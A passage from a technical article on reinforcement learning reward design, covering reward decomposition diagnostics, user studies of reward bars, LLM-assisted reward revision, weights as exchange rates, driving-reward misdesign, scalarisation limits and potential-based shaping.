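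Over ten Lunar Lander training runs, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the crash penalty's share started large and then shrank, which suggests that the agent first learns not to crash. The landing reward had almost no share early on. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept large shares, which the researchers read as possible over-reliance on shaping. Juozapaitis and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a different learner and a different measure, so the pattern probably comes from the game's reward rather than from either method. Several other components never had much influence, and a designer could consider removing them or raising their weights.

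### Three diagnoses

MacGlashan and colleagues also examined three faults in detail. In the first, the reward was fine, but the predictions for one component were wrong. They compared each component's predicted return with the return that a trained Lunar Lander agent went on to collect. Most predictions matched. Near the end of an episode, all of them became flat, which was right for most components but wrong for the landing reward.

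The simulator gives the landing reward only after the craft has rested on the ground for many steps. The observations don't change during that time. The correct prediction rises steadily, since at γ = 0.99 a reward of 100 is worth about 67 when it is 40 steps away and 99 when it is one step away. But the critic receives the same input at each of these steps, so it must give the same output.

The researchers added one observation, the time since all of the craft's velocities had dropped almost to zero. They trained two new models on 2,000 recorded flights to predict the landing return, one with the extra observation and one without, and tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. The extra observation reduced the typical error (root mean square) from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.521 to 0.996. The test measured only prediction.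 The agent could already land, and the researchers do not claim that it landed better afterwards. With a single value for the total reward, the designer might have noticed an error at touchdown but would have had to guess which of nine components caused it.

The second fault was a penalty with a positive value. A crash can only cost points, so the crash component can never be worth more than zero. Once the agent had learned to land, however, its crash predictions drifted above and below zero. The effect was strongest when the researchers cut the memory of past experience from a million steps to 20,000, and they used this setting for their demonstration. They corrected it by capping the training target at zero,

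target = min(0, r + γQ(s′, a′))

and by adding a loss for any positive prediction. The corrected values were easier to interpret, though the policy performed no differently.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found that their HRA agent predicted much larger positive values for penalties, and they traced these to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each update. Early in training, Adam's updates could push a prediction slightly above zero. The error then grew because the learner builds new targets from its own predictions.

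A total value can be positive or negative, so neither error would be obvious without the components. Components can also be checked against upper bounds. With γ = 0.99, the Humanoid's survival bonus is worth at most 500, so a critic that predicts 700 for it is wrong, however plausible its total looks. These checks detect only impossible values, so they would miss a crash prediction of −5 where −50 is correct.

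The third case does concern the reward. The harder Bipedal Walker task, which has obstacles, rewards forward progress and penalises falling. Random movements are far more likely to make the robot fall than to move it forward, so the agent learns about falling first. It can then settle into standing still, which avoids the penalty but earns nothing. Early in training, the falling penalty had far more influence than the reward for forward progress, and both the predicted and the collected returns for forward progress were close to zero. As the agent improved, forward progress became the more influential component.

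MacGlashan and colleagues therefore started the falling penalty at a weight of 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Because component values do not include the weights, the critic did not have to relearn its predictions each time the weight changed, as a critic of the total reward would. Over ten runs, agents trained with the changing weight made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps, and forward progress had the larger influence from early on.

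(Anyone who wants to repeat this should be careful with the schedule. The appendix describes a rise that brings the weight close to 1 after a million steps. With the constants printed there, the formula starts at about 0.000004 and passes 0.96 after only 5,100 steps.)

The experiment supports the diagnosis, since weakening the suspected component had the predicted effect. It doesn't show that the agent would otherwise have failed. MacGlashan and colleagues say that SAC-D eventually learns good policies for both tasks without such changes, and they present the cases to demonstrate a way of working. They also compared only a constant falling penalty with a changing one. An experienced designer might have tried a smaller falling penalty without seeing an influence plot.

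In a later run, the same plot helped to explain a single episode. Forward progress had the larger influence at nearly every step, but the falling penalty outweighed it when the robot was about to drop into a pit and when it could not get past an obstacle. At the obstacle, the robot stood still because falling would have been worse. The researchers suggest that if the obstacle was passable, the agent needed more exploration.

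### Do reward bars help people?

The people reading the component values in these cases had built the tools. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether component values help people with no training in AI. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which each decision was which of four objects to attack. The agent had six reward types, such as damage to an enemy fort and damage to a friendly one.

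At each of 14 decisions, the participants predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw reward bars, which showed the predicted value of each component for each action. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's predictions, and a fourth saw both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

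Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps raised scores was weaker (p = 0.086).

Eight participants found a flaw in the agent, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The agent's critic predicted heavy damage to friendly forts even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never attacked a friend if it had any other option. This happened because Sarsa includes random exploratory moves in its value estimates. Eight people is a small number, and most of those who saw the bars missed the flaw.

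The reward bars did not reliably help people predict what the agent would do next. They seemed to help at some decisions, but at one, everyone who had only reward bars guessed wrong. At three decisions, the people with both aids did worst and the people with neither did best. Some participants with both aids complained of having too much to take in, and that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues caution that they had simplified the game and that 14 decisions may have been too few to learn from.

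In two later experiments, reported in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out what different agents prioritised most, which is closer to the question a designer would ask. Participants, recruited through the paid-task platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, compared pairs of components, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and judged which one the agent favoured or whether it favoured neither. After screening, the motorway simulator experiment had 127 participants and the Ms. Pac-Man experiment had 159.

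Half of the conditions showed people still images with reward bars, and the other half showed them short videos without bars. Some conditions used randomly sampled moments, and others used moments that a program called HIGHLIGHTS had picked because the choice of action mattered a lot.

Reward bars led to more correct answers in both experiments (p below 0.02 on the motorway and below 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man). Picking important moments helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to the reward bars made no significant difference overall. The combination may help when two priorities are close. One motorway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With reward bars and important moments, 55% of participants ranked these two correctly, compared with 44% for reward bars and random moments, and 18% and 26% for the two video conditions. Guessing among three options would be right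 about a third of the time. For a Ms. Pac-Man agent with a slight preference for ghosts over ordinary pills, no condition exceeded 31%.

The Ms. Pac-Man result should be discounted somewhat for two reasons. First, Septon and colleagues determined each agent's real preferences partly from its component values, which the reward bars also display. They acknowledge that reward bars may have suited the task too well. Second, their agents learned with HRA, so the bars correctly showed the numbers that each agent added up to choose an action, but not how much of each reward it would go on to collect.

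The experiment showed that an agent's priorities can be hard to infer from a list of its rewards. One agent weighted all four components equally and earned 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. It still concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze is full of them.

People who saw reward bars gave more correct answers than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied. Evaluating such tools by asking users whether they like them could therefore miss this benefit.

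The more recent *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to let an operator ask in plain language why a controller acted as it did. The test case was a SAC controller that keeps water at set levels in four connected tanks. If the question is about expected results, the language model rewrites the reward code to return separate components. The program then simulates forward from the current state and shows how much of each component arrives and when.

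This approach needs no special critic and works on an already trained controller. It also avoids the kind of prediction error found in Lunar Lander, although it depends on an accurate simulator. Kim and colleagues report 96.7% accuracy with GPT-4.1, but this measures how often the system matched a question to the right analysis tool, not whether operators understood the controller any better.

### Can a language model repair a reward from its components?

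A language model can also read the component log and rewrite the reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated task and a short description of the goal, and had it write 16 candidate reward functions. It then trained a policy on each one, scored the policies with a separate measure of success, and returned the best candidate to GPT-4 for revision. Each task had five independent runs of five rounds each.

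Each candidate had to return its components by name as well as the total. GPT-4 then received the value of every component at regular points during training, together with the success measure. The instructions included three rules:

- If success stays close to zero, rewrite the whole reward.
- If a component hardly changes during training, the learner cannot optimise it as written, so rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
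- If a component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

To test whether the component values mattered, Ma and colleagues removed them from the feedback given to GPT-4 and left only the success measure. The average score on nine Isaac Gym tasks, normalised against rewards written by human experts, fell by 28.6%, and the loss was greater for robots with more joints. This is probably the most direct evidence that tracking components improves a reward, because the comparison changes only the feedback. With the component values included, the system beat the expert rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. A human designer might gain more or less than GPT-4 did from the same numbers.

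The rules are rough because they rely on a component's size and how much it varies over training, and neither is the same as influence. Once the Humanoid can stay upright, its survival bonus is nearly constant and larger than every other component, so it would be marked for change under two of the rules, even though the learner may simply have earned the full bonus. A component can also vary a lot, and look useful, only because it follows another one.

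Component names can mislead too. In one published example, GPT-4 revised a reward for a robot hand that turns an object, adding a penalty for spinning the object too fast. In the printed code, the penalty is largest just above the speed limit and shrinks towards zero as the object spins faster. A reader who trusted the name "angular velocity penalty" would see the penalty falling in a log and mistake that for progress.

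Eureka used component values to suggest revisions, but it chose among candidates by the success measure alone. For the Humanoid, that measure was forward progress, which didn't account for how the body moved. Ma and colleagues therefore tried a version in which a person watched the Humanoid and described what to change. They showed videos of both versions to 20 people, and a large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower. Its gait looked safer and more stable, which no component or success score had measured.

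Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this step in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. In their system, GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with one component for each. It then analyzes videos of the trained policies and describes what went wrong before revising the reward. They compared the system with Eureka, also running on GPT-5, on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four for a simulated humanoid.

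Both systems did well on most of the tabletop tasks, but they differed on the humanoid tasks. In one, the robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Eureka's robot threw the package to the target instead. Throwing and pushing can look the same in the component statistics, since both get the package to the target and are rewarded for it. The new system had a similar success rate and followed the instructions more closely.

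The comparison has some weaknesses. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged from videos how well each robot had followed its instructions, and no person confirmed the result. Unlike Eureka, the new system also had a similar video score for selecting its rewards and used subtasks, so its advantage may not come entirely from watching the robot. The package example doesn't depend on these scores, however. Nobody had written a component for gentle handling, so even a perfect record of the existing components could not have distinguished the two deliveries. Lee and colleagues' system could add that component after watching the video.

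## What does a component weight commit the designer to?

The reward for the robot that threw its package had no component for gentle handling. A reward can also have all the right components and still produce the wrong behaviour, because the weights give them the wrong relative importance. A designer can often find this fault, called misweighting, before any training by working out which trade-offs the weights imply.

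### Weights as exchange rates

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a weight as the amount one unit of a component's value adds to the total. Dividing one weight by another therefore gives an exchange rate. In the Humanoid environment, forward speed has a weight of 1.25 and the control cost has a weight of 0.1, so 1 m/s of speed is worth 1.25 / 0.1 = 12.5 units of squared torque. All else equal, a gait that is 1 m/s faster raises the reward only if it adds less than 12.5 units of squared torque.

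Which policy is best depends only on the ratios between the weights. If the designer doubles all four of the Humanoid's weights, every return doubles and the ranking of policies stays the same. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox contrasts this with adding a constant to every step's reward, which preserves the ranking only if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. A fall ends the Humanoid's episode, so the size of its per-step survival bonus can affect the ranking. In the earlier comparison, the runner that fell after 900 steps earned more than the walker that lasted all 1,000. Raising the bonus from 5 to anything above 13.4 would make the walker earn more.

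The exchange rate that a weight sets also depends on the units of measurement. If a programmer switches the speed measurement from m/s to km/h and leaves the weight at 1.25, the same walk earns 4.5 per step instead of 1.25. Keeping the old trade-off would require a weight of about 0.35.

Even with the right units, the rate can mislead a designer who does not know how far each component can vary. The Humanoid's torque limits cap its control cost at 0.272 per step, so no reduction in effort could make up for losing 1 m/s of speed. If the designer copies the weights to a robot whose torques can be ten times as large, the cap rises to 27.2 per step, and the robot would have to move at nearly 22 m/s to offset that cost. The same weights that made effort a minor consideration for the Humanoid could make it overwhelm the speed reward for the new robot.

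One remedy is to rescale each component by its range, so that 0 is the worst value and 1 is the best. A weight then measures the value of improving that component from worst to best. Teoh and colleagues do something similar when they score sets of policies, because the usual score gives more influence to whichever objective has the larger numbers. Their scaling uses the lowest and highest values found among Pareto-optimal policies, which a designer normally doesn't know before training.

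A weighted sum also keeps the exchange rate constant, however much of each component the learner already has. Hayes and colleagues describe a case where this is right, in which the user can buy and sell the goods on an open market and the weights are their prices. Many trade-offs have no constant rate. A passenger might accept a slightly rougher ride to arrive a minute earlier, but no number of saved minutes would make up for a serious injury. Designers can build some variation in the exchange rate into the components themselves. Because the Humanoid's control cost squares the torque, raising one torque from 0 to 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.001, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the reward by 0.007.

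### Eight checks on driving rewards

The most detailed examination of published exchange rates concerns self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. These were all they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected autonomous-driving venues. They studied ten closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details, and developed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

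| Check | What to look for | What the review found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of its results | Present in 13 of 19 publications |
| Preference order | A clearly worse outcome with a higher return | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving is worth as much as staying parked | Far too high in all 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that earns more reward | No catastrophic case, but one racing car kept to the track centre at the expense of its racing line |
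| Missing components | Important results that earn or cost nothing | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant components | Two components that measure the same result | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the trained agent behaved well | All 8 publications whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing reward details, discount factor, time step or ending conditions | 9 of the 10 studied closely |

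For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would rather have the parked car. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten rewards, since collisions were impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. (One of the seven belongs to a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by road-safety standards.)

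For example, the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage. If damage runs from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues assume, a total wreck cancels only 0.02 millimetres of progress. If it ran from 0 to 500,000, a total wreck would cancel 10 metres, which would still be far too little. On a 1 km trip, Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 501 for the car that crashes halfway and 0 for the parked car.

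A larger collision penalty is not always enough to make a reward rank staying parked above crashing. One of the seven rewards, from a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues, penalises the gap between the car's speed and a target speed. A car that stays parked until the time limit gets a return of about −3,711, while one that crashes halfway gets about 175. The collision penalty is 50, and raising it to 1,000 would still leave the crash with a much higher return. The designer would also have to reconsider the penalty for standing still.

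### Turning weights into a crash rate

The two remaining rewards rank the parked car above the crash, but they could still favour very dangerous driving. To test this, Knox and colleagues add a third outcome, a successful trip, and ask how often the car must succeed before driving is worth as much as staying parked. If p is the probability of success, the two options are equal when

return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

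Solving for p gives the indifference point:

p = [return(parked) − return(crash)] / [return(success) − return(crash)]

Whenever the chance of success is higher than p, driving has the higher expected return. To compare p with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance. For every crash there are p / (1 − p) successful trips, and the crash itself happens halfway through another one, so

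km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip in km

In 2018, for example, Isele and colleagues designed a reward for crossing road junctions. It subtracts 0.01 at each 0.2-second step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. The task has a time limit of 20 seconds, and Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing is about 20 metres and takes 4 seconds.

| Outcome | Time penalty | Collision | Arrival | Return |
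| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crosses in 4 seconds | −0.2 | 0 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Stays parked for 20 seconds | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Crashes after 2 seconds | −0.1 | −10 | 0 | −10.1 |

The indifference point is 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835, which means roughly five successful crossings, or 0.11 km, per crash. Under this reward, a car that crashed every 120 metres would have a higher expected return than one that never moved. The penalty for waiting is part of the problem. Without it, the distance would rise to 0.26 km, which is still far too short.

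The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, comes out at 1.02 km per crash, the most cautious of the nine. (The appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, which would give only 0.2 km. The reward formula actually gives about −2,342, and this agrees with the published 1.02 km.)

Knox and colleagues compare the rewards with human driving, using figures from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). American drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2014 and 2015, or one every 112,000 km. Knox and colleagues assume that being drunk multiplies the risk by 37, which reduces the distance to about 3,000 km. None of the nine rewards requires a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would by this estimate. Knox and colleagues put the gap for LeTS-Drive at a factor of 2,000,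 though the figures they cite give nearly 3,000. Drivers in their sixties, the safest group in the AAA data, went about 670,000 km between crashes.

The comparison is rough. Police reports leave out small bumps that a simulator would count as collisions, and Knox and colleagues had to assume several speeds and trip lengths. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all of the papers used it in training, so the results describe the reward as written rather than exactly what each learner maximised. But these problems would have to change the results by a factor of thousands to make even the best of the nine rewards acceptable.

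Solving the same equation for the penalty gives the weight that a given safety standard requires. With 1 km trips and the CARLA reward of 1 per metre, the collision penalty must be about 3 million to match the drunk teenager and about 113 million to match a sober one. Few people would think of such numbers when writing a reward by hand, and some training code would clip them before they reached the learner.

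Large penalties can also keep an agent from learning. A beginning driver crashes often, so with a large collision penalty, staying parked may score better than driving with its current policy, and the agent may never leave the parking space. The walking robot that stood still to avoid a falling penalty had a similar problem. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This seems right for both training and safety, because the small early weight only helps the agent learn, and the final weight still reflects the risk that people would accept.

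### Counting the same result twice

Exchange rates are harder to read when components overlap. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs. A crash that damages the car incurs both penalties, so if the designer meant each one to cover the full damage, the reward penalises that damage twice.

The designer can't simply drop either component, because the collision penalty also covers injuries to people and the repair penalty also discourages driving that wears out the car. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the car, then dropping the last part because the repair costs already include it.

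Robot rewards may well have the same problem. The Unitree G1's reward penalises both tilting and falling, and a robot that topples over does both. The overlap can also make a component's influence hard to measure. If two components discourage the same action, removing either one may barely change the best action, since the other still discourages that action. A designer who removes them one at a time might conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would change the behaviour.

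Knox and colleagues also explore expressing every component in money, so that the designer can add them without separate weights. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so cutting someone's risk of death by one in a million is worth $11.60. Other people can check a value judgement more easily when it is stated in money than when it is a bare weight of 0.00002, though the designer still has to make the judgement. Passenger comfort and partial progress towards a destination still have no obvious price.

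### Compromises that no weights select

Most designers train an agent, watch it and change the weights, without calculating exchange rates. In Knox's survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Hayes and colleagues object that an engineer who does this is guessing both what the affected people want and how the agent will respond to a new weight. For instance, doubling the weight on a power station's output may not double the output.

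The response to a new weight can even be a sudden jump. Suppose a robot has three possible policies. Policy A returns 10 on component 1 and 0 on component 2, written (10, 0). Policy B is a compromise that returns (4, 4), and policy C returns (0, 10). Component 1 has weight w, and component 2 has weight 1 − w.

| w | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Best policy | Best policy if B returned (6, 6) |
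| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | C | C |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | C | B |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | A and C tie | B |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | A | B |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | A | A |

B's total is always 4, but the better of A and C always has at least 5. So no weights can select B, even though neither A nor C beats it on both components. As w passes 0.5, the best policy changes from C to A. If B returned (6, 6) instead, it would be the best policy for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

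On a graph with one component on each axis, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The best policy is the last available point this line touches as it slides outwards. The line joining A and C passes through (5, 5). A compromise at (6, 6) lies beyond that line, so it can be the last point touched, but a compromise at (4, 4) can't be because it lies behind the line.

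Someone tuning these weights by hand would see one extreme behaviour at 0.45 and the other at 0.55. A finer search, at 0.49 and 0.51 for example, would not find the compromise, and the designer could easily mistake the jump for unstable learning. Logging the two components separately would show the jump, but it couldn't prove that a compromise exists, since the agent may never have tried one.

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) established this limit for reinforcement learning in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* summarises their result as showing that linear weights cannot find deterministic policies whose expected returns lie in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of values that Pareto-optimal policies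 achieve. A concave region is a dent like the one at B. To see why, suppose some mixture of A and C beats B on every component. With positive weights, the mixture's total is then higher than B's. The mixture's total is an average of the totals for A and C, so at least one of those totals must also exceed B's.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares algorithms in environments with discrete actions and also reports that scalarisation often approximates the Pareto front poorly.

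The restriction to deterministic policies matters here, because a robot that flips a coin before each episode to choose between A and C gets an average return of (5, 5), which is better than B on both components. Hayes and colleagues explain that such mixtures of policies found with linear weights are enough to reach every Pareto-optimal average. A designer who cares only about long-run averages and accepts a coin flip therefore loses nothing by using weighted sums.

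But each episode of the coin flip returns either (10, 0) or (0, 10), never (5, 5). Suppose the designer scores results by their lower component. If the designer applies this rule to the average returns, the coin flip scores 5 and B scores 4. If the designer applies it to each episode, the coin flip scores 0 every time, while B still scores 4 (if its returns don't vary).

Hayes and colleagues call the first criterion scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. In their example, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for arriving late on some days by arriving early on others, but a commuter who is fined for every late arrival needs each journey to be on time. Randomising can also be unacceptable in itself. Patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and nobody living below a dam would want a policy that sometimes opens all the gates, even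 if its average result were good.

Even when the desired policy is itself a mixture, weights may fail to select it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

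We can check what happens if the designer pays the robot 1 for each step at the base and some fixed amount for each step in a region:

- If one region pays more than the other, the best policy never visits the worse-paid region.
- If both regions pay the same amount below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can. It then spends only half its time in the regions, when it needs to spend two thirds.
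- If both pay the same amount above 1, the robot does best by entering a region and never leaving.
- If everything pays 1, all policies earn the same, including the one that stays in the first region forever.

So the right policy can at most tie with the best wrong one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by setting the required shares directly and letting the weights change while the robot runs.

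Hayes and colleagues also describe a practical case where it helped to look beyond one set of weights. The task was to control a piston in a wet clutch so that the clutch engaged quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining the two aims and found some better policies. Designers often stop trial and error once results are acceptable, because a single training run doesn't show what other trade-offs were available.

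### Shaping rewards whose weight does not matter

There is one kind of component that commits the designer to no exchange rate. Potential-based shaping, which Knox credits to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, gives the learner hints without changing which policies are best. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

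F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a better state and loses when it moves back. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the designer also sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the episode started and not on what the agent did. With a weight of 10, the shaping reward changes every policy's return from that start by −10Φ(s₀), so the policies keep the same order. The shaping component's value is −Φ(s) for every action in state s, so it does not affect the choice between accurately valued actions.

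Ordinary progress bonuses lack this property. In an example from Knox's slides, an agent on a grid gets 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. Without discounting, the agent can step back and forth forever and collect unlimited reward. A potential-based version would subtract 1 for each step back, so the loop would earn nothing.

Potential-based shaping also requires the potential to be zero when the episode ends. CARLA's reward of 1 per metre resembles shaping with distance travelled as the potential, except that a car that crashes after 500 metres keeps its 500 points. With proper shaping and no discounting, the potential would return to zero at the crash and the car would lose all 500. A successful trip would also lose its progress points at the end, so the designer would need a separate reward for arriving. That reward and the collision penalty would then determine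 which risks are worth taking.

The weight can still affect how fast the agent learns, which is why designers use shaping. Knox warns that they often overlook the method's assumptions, including that the learner stores its values in a table. A neural network only approximates those values, so a large shaping weight could still change the policy that training finds. Cutting an episode off at a time limit can also break the cancellation if the last state's potential isn't zero. Of the eight closely studied driving papers that used shaping, none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee. Their weights on staying in lane or overtaking therefore set trade-offs with the other components, as ordinary reward weights do, and a learner could give up some safety to earn more reward for those behaviors.

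## Why can the effective weight differ from the written one?

The exchange rates in the previous section follow from the reward as the designer writes it. The training code may rescale, discount or clip that reward before it changes the policy, and some components hardly vary. A component's effective weight is how much it influences the learner's choices once these effects are included. It can differ greatly from the weight written in the code, and it can change during training even when the written weight is fixed.

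### Size and spread

A learner compares actions, so a reward component affects its choice only if it differs between them. In the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a simulated runner's reward is its forward speed in m/s minus 0.1 times the sum of its squared torques. Every episode runs for the full 1,000 steps, according to Gym's *Half Cheetah*, which documents the older versions.

Every episode has the same length, so adding a constant 5 to the reward at each step doesn't change how policies rank. If one action leads to 6 m/s and another to 7 m/s, the rewards (ignoring torque) are 11 and 12. The constant makes up nearly half of each reward, but the difference between them comes entirely from speed.

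A component's effective weight depends on how much the component varies as well as on its written weight. The written weights on speed and squared torque are 1 and 0.1, a ratio of 10 to 1. If the gaits the learner tries range from 4 to 8 m/s in speed and from 2 to 4 in squared torque, speed can change the reward by 4 and squared torque can change it by 0.2, a ratio of 20 to 1. Late in training, the speeds may differ by only 0.5 m/s. If squared torque still varies as much as before, the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1.

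A term's scale also depends on whether the code sums or averages it. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2018) compares the rewards for a running humanoid in several simulators. The version for MuJoCo, the physics engine behind Gymnasium's robots, multiplies the summed control cost by 0.1. Roboschool, another set of simulated robots, first divides the 0.1 by the number of controls. With 20 controls, each with a squared value of 0.25, the first method subtracts 0.5 and the second 0.025.

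### Rewards that go flat

Many walking rewards use an exponential to pay for following a commanded speed. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination*, trained a four-legged robot with an arm on its back, using

7 × exp(−error / 0.25)

where the error is the difference from the commanded speed in m/s.

| Error (m/s) | Reward | Gain from cutting the error by 0.1 m/s |
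| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.69 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 2.0 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The same improvement adds about 2,000 times as much reward at an error of 0.1 as at 2.0. Suppose that walking 0.1 m/s faster takes 500 more units of squared torque. The torque weight is −0.0002, so the extra torque lowers the reward by 0.1. Speeding up then increases the total reward at an error of 0.5 but not at 1.0. The commands go up to 1 m/s in each direction, so a robot that stands still can easily start with an error of 1.0. The reward would then give it little incentive to move, even though the tracking weight is 35,000 times the torque weight.

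Zhu and colleagues start the torque penalty and several similar penalties at zero and raise them steadily over the first 10,000 training steps, which they say speeds up learning. After 1,000 steps, the torque weight is a tenth of its final value. The extra effort in this example then lowers the reward by only 0.01, so speeding up is worth it even at an error of 1.0. The final weights alone would not explain how the robot learned to walk.

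Another option is a reward that changes at a constant rate. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (Asai, Noda and Morimoto, 2025) gives its simulated walkers 1 for each m/s up to the target speed and subtracts 1 for each m/s above it. An improvement of 0.1 m/s is then worth 0.1 at any speed. The drawback is that the incentive is weaker near the target. If both rewards have a maximum of 1, the exponential gives 0.33 for the last 0.1 m/s.

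### Steps, seconds and discounting

A robot receives some rewards continuously, such as those for speed, and others only when something happens, such as a fall. Changing how often the robot chooses an action can shift the balance between the two kinds.

Code for legged robots often multiplies every reward weight by the length of a time step in seconds. Zhu and colleagues train this way, and wty-yy's *Hunamoid Gym学习* describes the same scaling in the Humanoid-Gym library, where it is meant to keep accumulated rewards consistent. With this scaling, a tracking weight of 7 contributes at most 0.14 per step at 50 decisions per second and 0.07 at 100, so the maximum is 7 per second in both cases.

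But a fall happens only once, so under this convention the Unitree G1's weight of −200 for a fall gives a penalty of 4 at 50 decisions per second and only 2 at 100. Doubling the control rate therefore halves the penalty for a fall relative to the reward for walking, even though the written weights stay the same.

Asai and colleagues scaled a bonus to keep its relative weight constant when they trained a two-legged walker at 10, 5 and 3 decisions per second. The walker gets the bonus each time one leg passes the other, and its size is 0.02 times the number of decisions per second. At 10 decisions per second, the bonus is 0.2, and walking upright at the target speed brings in about 20 per second from the survival and speed components. At 3 decisions per second, the figures are 0.06 and about 6. At both rates, the bonus is about 1% of the reward those components give in a second. A fixed bonus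 of 0.2 would have been more than 3% at the slower rate.

A difference in time conventions probably also explains a puzzle about the Humanoid. Liang and colleagues list its speed weight as 0.25, while Gymnasium uses 1.25. Gymnasium divides the distance moved by 0.015 seconds, the length of five physics steps of 0.003 seconds. If the older code divided the distance by a single physics step, the reward per metre was the same:

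0.25 / 0.003 = 1.25 / 0.015 ≈ 83.3

These are very likely the same weight, because they match exactly. (The Farama Foundation gives the physics step as 0.001 seconds in one place but uses 0.003 in its calculation.) A reader who took the 0.25 as a reward per m/s would think 1 m/s was worth 2.5 units of squared torque, when it was worth 12.5.

Liang and colleagues also list a contact weight of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times Gymnasium's value. Time conventions can't explain that difference, since the contact cost doesn't involve dividing by time. The listed weight may be a mistake for 0.5 × 10⁻⁶.

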